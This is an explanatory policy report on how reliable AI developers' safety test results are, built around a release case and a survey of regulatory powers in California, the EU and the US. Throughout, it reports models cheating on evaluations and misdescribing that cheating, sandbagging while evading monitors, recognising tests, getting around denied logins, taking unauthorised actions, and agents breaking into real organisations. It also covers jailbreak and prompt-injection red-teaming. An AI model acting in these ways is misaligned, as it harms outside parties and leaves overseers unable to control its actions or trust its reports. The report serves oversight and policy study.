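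OpenAI was more careful with advanced cyber work, which it initially opened only to a small group of testers. Defenders would later get wider access through a configuration called Daybreak Blue. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to demonstrate an exploit under the standard safeguards and 92% under Daybreak Blue. A regulator would therefore need to know which configuration a test result applied to, even if the underlying model was the same.

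OpenAI warned that the safeguards might also interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

### What the tests measured

OpenAI published its results on launch day in a system card, the developer's report on a model's tests and safeguards. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how much judgment is needed to draw a conclusion from a score.

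In one biology test, Astra answered 38 of 60 questions correctly, or 63%. OpenAI's threshold, based on experts' answers, was 80%. But Astra had avoided fully answering many of the questions it got no credit for, because OpenAI had trained it to avoid giving dangerous help. When OpenAI counted these refusals as correct answers, the score rose to 90%. The adjustment is sensible, since a refusal doesn't show that the model lacks the knowledge, but it means that whether Astra scored well below or well above the threshold depended on how OpenAI chose to count refusals. Astra exceeded the threshold in three of the four tests of this kind, and OpenAI treated it as High.

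Four harder tests checked for signs of the Critical level in biology, and Astra scored below the threshold in all of them. It came closest in predicting how well variants of a virus would package their genetic material, scoring 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. OpenAI based that threshold on advice from internal and external experts and called it preliminary. The other three tests were new, and OpenAI set their thresholds partly from a survey of 14 outside experts, acknowledging that this was difficult. The thresholds are reasonable first attempts, but Astra would have exceeded a threshold of 0.5 in the packaging test.

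Alignment tests measure what a model tends to do, as well as what it can do. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI gave models extremely hard hacking problems and planted in the surrounding test equipment an easier target that a well-behaved model should leave alone. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the planted target in 55% of attempts at its highest reasoning setting, and Astra never did. In another test, models met a barrier such as a denied login. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around it 64% of the time and Astra 19%. OpenAI ran both tests without its outer safeguards, and most of the barriers were low-stakes, but 19% is still high for a model that people will leave to work alone.

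The company also replayed more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks with Astra in place of the original model. Astra received about half as many serious flags as GPT-5.6 Sol. These tasks are more realistic than invented ones, although OpenAI's engineers may not use the model as the public does. Even this many tasks can't rule out rare failures. When OpenAI ran a similar comparison for GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model it released later in September, it found no behaviour at the next level of severity in 50,319 tasks. By the 3/n formula, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 17,000.

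Safeguard tests check whether an attacker can get help that the model should refuse. Astra refused 91.5% of a fixed set of prompts written to trick models into helping with cyberattacks, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The comparison favors Astra because OpenAI chose prompts designed to defeat its earlier models. To reduce this bias, OpenAI took half the prompts from an automated attacker that it had not used in training Astra.

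Four private firms also tried to break the complete system and were told which safeguard had blocked them. None found an attack that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI's own automated attackers found new ways to get help with exploits, which the company then tried to block. The automated attackers had access to the model's private reasoning, the internal safeguard policies and an enormous amount of computing power. Because they succeeded with more access, the outside firms' failure is weaker evidence that the safeguards work than it first appears.

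Another outside tester, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), examined whether a monitor could still follow Astra's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Astra obeyed instructions about what to write there in 93% of cases, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI concluded that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but did not have time to finish testing it on longer tasks with tools. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. The company released it anyway, reasoning that alignment was the main protection and monitoring an additional one.

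For Astra's public version, OpenAI added a monitor that can pause a task if the model seems to be exceeding its instructions. The monitor runs alongside the model, so a harmful action may happen before the monitor pauses the task. It also doesn't cover every way of connecting to Astra.

### When internal tests stopped a release

OpenAI had planned to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026. On 28 September it confirmed that it had shelved the plan because the model had not met its safety and alignment standards (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model was better at finishing difficult tasks, but it sometimes carried on without asking permission or used outside tools when this could be unsafe. It also described what it had done less reliably. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that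 the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points.

The two changes may well be connected. A model that gives up easily is annoying to use, so a developer can train it to persist. But a model trained to persist may also try to get around restrictions, as it would any other obstacle. Digital Trends reported that OpenAI would investigate the cause and continue to refine the underlying model.

This is good evidence that a developer's own tests can stop a product it wants to sell. OpenAI gave up a planned launch shortly before its annual conference for software developers, while its rivals were also releasing models. It is weaker evidence that the tests would reliably do this again, because Jain described the faults in general terms and gave no pass mark that an outsider could apply to the next model. OpenAI had accepted a decline in one safety property, monitorability, when it released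 GPT-6 Astra, but refused to accept a decline in others for GPT-6.1. Both decisions fit its view that alignment matters more than monitoring, but nobody outside the company could have predicted them from the thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

### Who sets the thresholds

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework are similar to OpenAI's policy. Each company defines its own thresholds, so a Critical rating from OpenAI has no exact equivalent elsewhere. A regulator could not compare models from different developers by their ratings alone.

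The developers also slow down at different points. OpenAI has paused reinforcement learning and held back a finished model. Anthropic delayed the pretraining of new advanced models by six weeks. Pretraining is the first and usually largest part of training. Anthropic said the delay was unrelated to any safety incident, according to a report from the Greek technology site InfoCom, *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI complained that its pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it could not know whether other developers applied comparable standards.

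Apart from any legal duties, such a framework binds a company only as long as the company chooses to keep it. In August, OpenAI took its framework seriously enough to interrupt valuable work. The same month, it announced that it would revise the framework because the existing version focused too little on risks during training. That was a sensible reason, and a framework from 2023 could hardly have anticipated everything that happened in 2026. But a company that is free to revise its framework can also relax a threshold that has become inconvenient.

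OpenAI can also change the tests without changing the framework. For Astra, it retired two cybersecurity tests that had become too easy and began replacing two biology tests. In one of those biology tests, some early versions of the model had used a label the testers left in the software to infer how many answers were correct. A test with that flaw should not be kept for the sake of consistency. But OpenAI decides for itself when a test has stopped being useful and what should replace it, whereas in aviation the FAA agrees to the method before the manufacturer runs the test.

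### Beside a regulator's hold points

At OpenAI, some alignment tests block internal use, and a model can't advance without a safety review. For Astra's launch, the Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation based partly on an internal report about the safeguards, and OpenAI's leaders made the decision. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee such decisions. These steps give people who did not build the model a chance to object, but all of them belong to the same organisation.

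When the FAA withheld an authorization for the 777X, Boeing could not start the next flights. In the published account of Astra's release, nobody outside OpenAI had the power to stop the process in this way. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests for biological risks, and Irregular wrote and ran some tests themselves, but OpenAI decided what to do about the results. In most cases the same company wrote the test, judged the result and decided whether to release the model.

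The public received the evidence only when the model came out. OpenAI kept the full safeguards report private because some details could help attackers, which is a fair reason to withhold it from the public but not from a regulator with secure facilities. The company later made several changes to the system card, including adding warnings on 9 September about how much the alignment tests could prove and correcting health scores on 22 September that had come from a wrongly configured test. OpenAI deserves credit for these corrections, but a reviewer with access before the launch might have asked for them in time to affect the release decision.

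The product also keeps changing after launch. On 29 September, OpenAI added an appendix on "dots", agents that run continuously and use GPT-6 Astra. The model had already gone through its tests, but continuously running agents may encounter situations that those tests did not include. An aircraft maker would have to show the FAA that its old data still covered the new use, whereas OpenAI itself decides how much new testing such a product needs.

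OpenAI proposed going further in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in late September. It argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI conceded that it would be hard to make safety cases as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. By November it had begun to use them in its own process. They should make its reasoning easier to check, but they will act as a hold point only if someone independent can reject them.

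InfoCom reported that around the start of December, OpenAI's leaders also suggested common limits on how capable models may become. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before its model passed each limit. The proposal does not settle who would enforce the limits or what governments would do. OpenAI wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published its own figures, but it calculated them with internal code, and outsiders can't verify them.

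## How far can AI developers' test results be believed?

Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's perplexity figures, but even a score that anyone could reproduce may be misleading. The testers may have given the model too little time or too few tools. The model may have recognised the test and behaved differently, or found the answer by breaking the rules. The version people use may also differ from the one the developer tested.

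### When a weak set-up hides a capability

Evaluators use "elicitation" to mean getting a model to perform at its best. Poor elicitation can make a dangerous model look safe.

The best measurements concern how long testers let a model work. They usually cap the number of tokens, the short pieces of text a model reads and writes. In *More compute, more capability*, AISI ran models with much higher caps than usual. About 8% of its narrow hacking tasks needed at least 10 million tokens, and some needed as many as 50 million. With a cap below 10 million, the models would have failed all of these tasks.

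AISI also estimated the models' time horizon, meaning the length of hacking task, measured in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. The most capable models had a horizon of roughly two hours with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task, and 14 hours with 50 million tokens. A developer that reported only the first figure would describe its test accurately but understate the models' hacking ability, since their horizon was about seven times longer with the larger token limit.

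The token cap matters most for long tasks, which are probably the ones a regulator should worry about. A model uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour's work and billions on a week's work. One simulated attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model that AISI tested could finish it with fewer than 30 million tokens. Newer models also gain more from a higher cap than older ones did, so a cap that was adequate for last year's model may be too low for this year's.

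More tokens don't always help. On a set of health questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI found the largest gains where a model can check its own work, for example by running code it has written. A low token cap is therefore probably a bigger problem in hacking tests than in written biology questions. A reviewer can detect the problem fairly easily by asking for scores at several caps and seeing whether they were still rising when the test stopped.

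A model could also underperform deliberately, which evaluators call sandbagging. When OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to sandbag, the model did so without alerting monitors designed to catch it, according to its system card. OpenAI did not report that Astra sandbagged without being told to, but if a model ever did, a higher cap would not reveal it.

### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. Testers usually look for it in the chain of thought. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator that looks for deception and sabotage, found that Astra mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. At its maximum setting, Astra mentioned it in 50.6% of samples.

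In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Astra produced no false labels in another 20,000 runs in which the prompt explained the harm that false labels would cause. The 3/n bound would put the true rate in those conditions below 0.015%, but only if Astra behaves the same way in real work as in a test it may have recognised. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, given so much awareness of being tested and only three days of testing.

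The importance of this awareness depends on how often a model recognises a test without mentioning it. Suppose Astra recognised the label test in half of the 10,000 runs and falsified nothing in those. The 17 falsifications would then have come from the other 5,000 runs, a rate of 0.34%, which is still low. But if it recognised the test in 99% of runs, they would have come from only 100 runs, and the rate when Astra believed the task was real would be 17%. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, pointed out that Astra writes out less of its reasoning than earlier models did, so the true rate of awareness may be higher than the measured one.

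One remedy is to use realistic tasks. When OpenAI replayed its employees' coding tasks, Astra mentioned being tested in 9.6% of them, far less often than in Apollo's tests. OpenAI also had another model try to distinguish the original work from Astra's replay. It was wrong 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol after OpenAI excluded every task in which either of the two mentioned a test. This is better evidence that Astra improved than its results on invented scenarios, although it can't account for cases where a model recognized the test without saying so.

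Testers may struggle to hide who they are. In April 2026, AISI described placing an open-source agent in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite the institute's initial countermeasures, the agent worked out which organisation was running it and inferred the identity of a human operator.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model look more dangerous than it is, because a model that thinks a scenario is fictional may do things it would not do to real people. But a model may wrongly think a real situation is fictional. AISI noted that before some earlier security incidents, models from other developers had described parts of a real environment as simulated and then acted outside their instructions. A developer therefore can't dismiss bad behaviour in a test just because the model said the test was fake.

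### When the model cheats

METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, had trouble producing a usable score for GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR gives models more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, then estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In some tasks, the model exploited faults in the test to get at hidden answers.

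| How METR treated the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The middle estimate is so uncertain because excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. Its upper limit, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement.

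The choice of rule also affects how the model compares with its rivals. At 11.3 hours, it was roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. It would have been far ahead of Opus at 270 hours.

Counting cheating as failure makes sense for a customer who wants to know how much honest work the model can do. It is less cautious for a regulator, because a model that took a shortcut may also have been able to solve the task properly. Counting cheating as success can overstate the model's ability, because stealing an answer doesn't show that the model could have worked it out.

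METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared with it. The judgment may well be right, but it shows how an outside evaluator can come to rely on the developer's results when the evaluator's own test fails.

All five models that AISI examined, from OpenAI and Anthropic, tried to cheat in its hacking tests. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, also found models using leaked solutions and gaming the automatic graders in its tests.

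Testers cannot rely on a model to report its own cheating. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time when testers asked about it, and often had not mentioned it in their chain of thought. AISI's staff therefore read transcripts by hand before publishing capability scores. To the best of their knowledge, no successful cheating has inflated those scores, but reading by hand is slow, and they expect it to become harder as models find less obvious ways to cheat.

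The rate of cheating did not consistently rise or fall with model capability. AISI thinks the rate depends heavily on how a developer trains its model, so developers may be able to reduce it.

### Which version the testers used

A developer can copy a model exactly, so ensuring that the tested product matches the one people use should be easier for AI than for aircraft. But the AI product also includes instructions, tools, filters and monitors, and changing any of these can change the test results.

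In OpenAI's tests of simulated office work, GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions in 38.0% of cases. When OpenAI added its standard instructions on when to ask the user for approval, the rate fell to 7.4%. Astra's rate fell from 6.8% to 4.3%. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the 38.0% figure greatly overstates the risk in ordinary use, where the instructions are present, while the 7.4% figure understates it for anyone who runs the model without them.

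A developer may publish different figures for the same test. OpenAI wrote in its launch announcement that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time in the test with planted targets. The system card gives 55.4% at the maximum reasoning setting. Different settings probably explain the gap, but readers need to know the setting to compare either figure with another model's.

Outside testers don't always get the final model either. METR had the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" one, but Apollo tested a near-final version of Astra that OpenAI considered representative. If the remaining changes were small, Apollo's results probably apply to the final model, but Apollo could not confirm this without testing it.

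Testers sometimes have good reason to use a different version, for example when they remove a model's safeguards to measure its capabilities. Problems arise when someone uses the result to support a claim about the model with its safeguards in place.

### When the test does harm

Since July 2026, testers have also had to consider whether a test might harm someone. The incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face involved very difficult problems from a hacking benchmark. In a separate investigation, METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. Anadolu Agency reported that, later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests.

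OpenAI's models also broke into a real website during a test that Irregular ran. The models had internet access by mistake, and the website had the same name as a fictional company in the test, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Johnson reported for CyberScoop that Irregular told OpenAI that related incidents had occurred with other developers' models in the same test environment. If several developers hire the same specialist, one mistake in its set-up can affect all of them, much like the common-cause failures that engineers look for in aircraft.

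On 28 July AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a hacking test, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* reported that agents had acted against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Some tried to deceive software developers. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol, but its researchers cautioned that these came from a few connected behaviours and were not 19 separate cases.

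AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off some of the developers' safety filters to see what the models could do, so this was not an escape. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, found the outcome "entirely unsurprising" under those conditions. He has a point, but the same conditions also make a test more informative about what a determined attacker could achieve.

Making a test safer can therefore make it less realistic. A test without internet access is much less likely to harm outsiders, but it may miss capabilities that depend on the internet, and the model may recognise more easily that it is being tested. Government agencies that run these tests face the same trade-off. AISI has since tightened the security of its tests, and it ran its next test of this behaviour in a simulation with no connection to real systems.

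### Where inside and outside results disagree

In that simulation, AISI gave Astra a hard hacking challenge in which earlier attempts had failed and someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Other AI models simulated the responses of real systems. When the rules did not mention internet access, Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. When AISI ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra did so in 2 of 500 runs.

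Those results appeared in OpenAI's system card in early September, and AISI published its own account on 28 September. The Next Web reported that a pre-release version of Astra, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers (filters that block hacking work) switched off, had completed an unrequested attack in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The scenarios or the definition of an attack may have changed between the two sets of results.

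OpenAI's own test with planted targets had indicated the opposite. Inside and outside testers broadly agreed on other questions. The outside testers included Gray Swan, a company that tests whether hidden instructions in a file or web page can take control of a model.

| Question | OpenAI's result | Outside result |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model attack systems outside its task? | Astra 0%, GPT-5.6 Sol 55.4% | AISI: Astra 29.2%, GPT-5.6 Sol 6.3% |
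| Can hidden instructions take control of it? | Astra resisted 99.79% of attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol 96.23% | Gray Swan: 15 attempts succeeded at least once in 8.5% of cases for Astra, 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Does it misrepresent its work? | Astra about a quarter as often as GPT-5.6 Sol in coding tasks | Apollo: false labels in 0.17% of runs for Astra, 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| How well can it hack? | Astra much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and at the Critical level | Irregular: Astra much better, but neither solved a challenge in the hardest group |

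Even when test results agree on which model is safer, they can differ on how often attacks succeed. If each hidden instruction had a 0.21% chance of working, as in OpenAI's test, at least one of 15 independent attempts would succeed about 3% of the time. Gray Swan's figure was nearly three times higher, probably because Gray Swan used a curated set of strong attacks.

The disagreement in the first row is more serious, because a regulator that saw only OpenAI's test would have concluded that Astra was the safer model in this respect. Both results could still be accurate, because OpenAI offered its models two planted targets, while AISI offered what looked like the open internet. OpenAI had penalised cheating and unauthorised actions during training, and Astra may have learned restraint that carried over to the planted targets but not to AISI's scenario. OpenAI later acknowledged, in an addition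 to the system card, that a zero in its test was limited evidence about other tasks.

AISI's figure does not mean that the public version of Astra would launch an attack in 29% of hacking tasks, because that version has the classifiers that AISI switched off and a monitor that can pause a task. AISI had also designed the scenario to tempt the model. Astra often considered whether the environment was simulated and sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked only when it had correctly concluded that nothing was real, the result would be much weaker evidence about real use. AISI was still investigating this possibility when OpenAI released the model.

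The result weakens OpenAI's case for treating alignment as the main protection. The model's alignment often failed in AISI's scenario, so protection depends more on the classifiers and the monitor. This probably matters most for organisations that use Astra with fewer safeguards for advanced security work. They can reduce the risk by stating clearly what is off limits, although nobody can list every forbidden action in advance. AISI's clearer rule cut the rate by a factor of 30.

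### Bad news from developers, and the limits on outsiders

Developers do publish results that make them look bad. OpenAI included AISI's attack figures and Apollo's doubts in its system card, and it later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. A developer has little reason to invent bad news, so a regulator can reasonably give more weight to a worrying result than to a reassuring one from the same company.

METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught and reported bad behaviour in GPT-5.6 Sol. It reasoned that if the company could detect cheating and attempts to hide it, it would probably also detect more serious problems, such as a model systematically seeking power. But METR said it could become more worried if future models showed much less bad behaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

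By that reasoning, a clean result could mean either that the developer had fixed the problem or could no longer detect it. METR says evaluators need deep access to a developer's internal systems to tell which, and ordinary pre-release testing doesn't provide this.

Outside evaluators also work under severe time pressure. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio agreed to test Astra in five business days, got four, and reduced the scope of its assessment as a result. It also cites a voluntary standard for evaluators, which suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

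The evaluators are not fully independent either. OpenAI had the right to review METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol and could have blocked conclusions that depended on confidential information. METR did not change its conclusions, but it warned the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. METR uses AI companies' models for free but takes no other payment from them. It has acknowledged that its need for access encourages it to stay on good terms with the companies.

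More time and stronger legal rights would help with these problems, but less with evaluation awareness, because a model may recognise an outsider's test as easily as a developer's. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people could lose control of AI, told NPR that it was very difficult to know whether results applied outside the specific settings of a test.

Mallen nevertheless thought there was fairly strong evidence that current models don't game their tasks to serve any goal beyond the task itself. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack fits that view, since the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test would score them. A long-term plan by the models is therefore a less likely explanation for the attack, though Hugging Face was attacked either way.

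## What may governments now do with AI developers' test results?

METR can test a model only if the developer agrees. A government can instead pass a law that lets it receive the developer's results, demand more information, test the model, require an outside audit or block the release. As of early December 2026, California can receive developers' results, and the European Union can do most of these things. But neither makes a developer wait for official approval before releasing a model, and the US federal government still relies mainly on voluntary agreements.

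### What California receives

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom approved in September 2025, mostly gives the state information. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

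When a large developer releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators took part. The summaries can appear in a system card, and nobody in the state government has to read them first. They are due "before, or concurrently with" the release, so a company can publish them on launch day, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra.

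Under the law, releasing a model to selected customers counts as deployment, but giving it to an outside organisation mainly for testing does not. This distinction is sensible, because otherwise a company would have to report its results before an evaluator could help produce them. For models that only its own employees use, a stage that the public rarely sees, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any catastrophic risk assessment, normally every three months.

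Summaries are limited evidence, however. The FDA could not have caught the copied animal tests from summaries alone. A summary of an AI test would be unlikely to show that the token cap was low or that the model recognised the test.

SB 53 does more to hold companies to their promises. A large developer must comply with the framework it has published, and California's attorney general can seek civil penalties if it doesn't. The law also bars the developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. But the company still chooses its own thresholds and can change its framework without the state's consent. If the change is material, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

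SB 53 requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition is fairly narrow, covering incidents that cause death, injury or catastrophic harm, and cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Nobody reported deaths or a billion dollars of damage when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Whether the law required a report would therefore probably depend on whether the agents had deceived OpenAI, although a regulator would want to know about the break-in either way.

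### "Trust but verify"

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends California's SB 53 as a way to act before the evidence is complete. Regulating too early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. The law therefore lets companies design their own safety practices, since they have much of the expertise, and requires them to disclose the evidence behind those practices. Government bodies are then supposed to check the companies' claims, and lawmakers can use what they learn to write better rules.

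SB 53 is a reasonable start, but it relies more on trust than on verification. The Office of Emergency Services can compare a company's summaries with its incident reports, but the law gives it no right to test a model.

California's best tool for verifying developers' test results may be its whistleblower protection. A developer may not retaliate against covered employees for reporting to the attorney general or a federal authority if they have reasonable cause to believe that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. Japan's nuclear regulator learned of Chubu Electric's false earthquake data from a whistleblower. An employee of an AI developer could similarly reveal a failed test that the company left out of its summary.

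Singer, Ziosi and colleagues accept that California should build on SB 53 by developing more capacity for evaluating models, making sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and preparing for AI systems that fully automate AI research. The shortage of experts affects their own group too. Since working on the report, one contributor has joined the Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic and an adviser has joined OpenAI. These moves show how often the same people may work for the regulator and the companies it oversees, but they don't discredit the report.

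California's law, SB 53, has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Unlike SB 53, Illinois's SB 315 requires an annual independent audit, starting in 2028.

### When officials can test the model

The European Union has stronger powers. Its AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model has such risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Article 55 requires these developers to evaluate their models, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

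Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. Article 91 lets it demand documents and other information from the company. Article 92 lets it evaluate the model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if that information is not enough to judge compliance or if it wants to investigate systemic risks. It can also request access to the source code. The Commission therefore has the legal basis for a confirmatory test, but it still needs people who can design one.

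The Code of Practice is a voluntary guide to complying with the Act. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test a model before release, in addition to testing it themselves. A company may skip the outside evaluation if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, or if the company has searched for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. The second exception is practical while evaluators are scarce, but it means that a shortage of evaluators leads to less outside testing rather than a delayed release.

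In the United States, developers give federal testers access voluntarily. CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, has had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to receive major new models before and after their release. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not cover every frontier developer. Congress has also not formally authorized CAISI. A draft House bill from June 2026 would have done so and provided $100 million a year for three years, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The UK's AISI, which tested Astra, also depends on developers' agreement.

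President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), set up a second voluntary route. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests to decide which models have cyber capabilities advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a covered model to other trusted partners. An earlier draft asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

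The order expressly does not authorise a mandatory licence or any requirement for official clearance before release. It also sets no consequence if the government's tests go badly. The Congressional Research Service warns that the scheme could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or the review is too short. A more basic gap is that the scheme focuses on cyber capabilities, so it would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking.

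Secrecy makes the scheme harder to judge. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the White House met leading AI companies in early August to discuss the framework but kept it private, which displeased smaller developers. Keeping the test questions secret makes sense because a model might otherwise learn the answers in training, but that reason does not apply to the procedure. Before the tests begin, the FAA tells a manufacturer what it must show. An AI company that doesn't know the rules can't prepare its evidence in the same way.

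### Who audits the developer

California passed two more laws in September 2026 to develop a supply of outside assessors. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the first gives the state's Government Operations Agency until the start of 2028 to act on selecting and regulating "independent verification organizations", which are bodies with proven expertise in assessing AI risks and choosing how to assess them. The second, AB 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive.

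Neither law appears to oblige a frontier developer to hire anyone. The office of SB 813's author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework". Under an early draft, if someone sued over harm from a certified model, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the person suing could show otherwise. Lawmakers removed that provision, which avoided rewarding companies for finding a lenient certifier but also left them with less reason to seek an assessment.

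Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia committed to outside audits in the White House accord of 29 September 2026. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The one-page accord calls for each company to have internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives the reports. It isn't legally enforceable, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it does not create a common, government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method.

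The wording also limits what the auditors would examine. They would assess whether a company's "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). An auditor could confirm that every control works as the company designed it without asking whether the model is too dangerous to release. TÜV Rheinland similarly audited PIP's quality system but missed the unapproved silicone in its implants.

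The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill from July 2026, would require independent audits and transparency reports from large developers (Washington Examiner, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). It follows California law in many details. For example, it defines deployment in nearly the same way, with the same exception for giving a model to someone who will evaluate it (U.S. House, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

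### Who can stop a release

Of these enacted laws, the EU AI Act gives regulators the most power. Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a company to reduce a model's risks, or to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can fine a company that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But a model can go on sale before the Commission has formed any view of it, and a recall is little use once people have copied the model's public weights.

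US officials have made a developer suspend access to a model at least once without a licensing law. The Congressional Research Service mentioned in a July 2026 brief that the administration had required this of Anthropic for a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. The brief does not identify the legal authority for the action. Such emergency action may sometimes be necessary, but a company can't plan for it as Boeing can plan for a hold point, and outsiders can't easily tell whether the evidence justified it.

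Several proposals would give governments a clearer power. The most detailed is the American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before its first release, and again before releasing a substantially modified version. They would also have to share information about training, safety tests and release plans. The NSA would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days and, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*, could extend this once by another 30.

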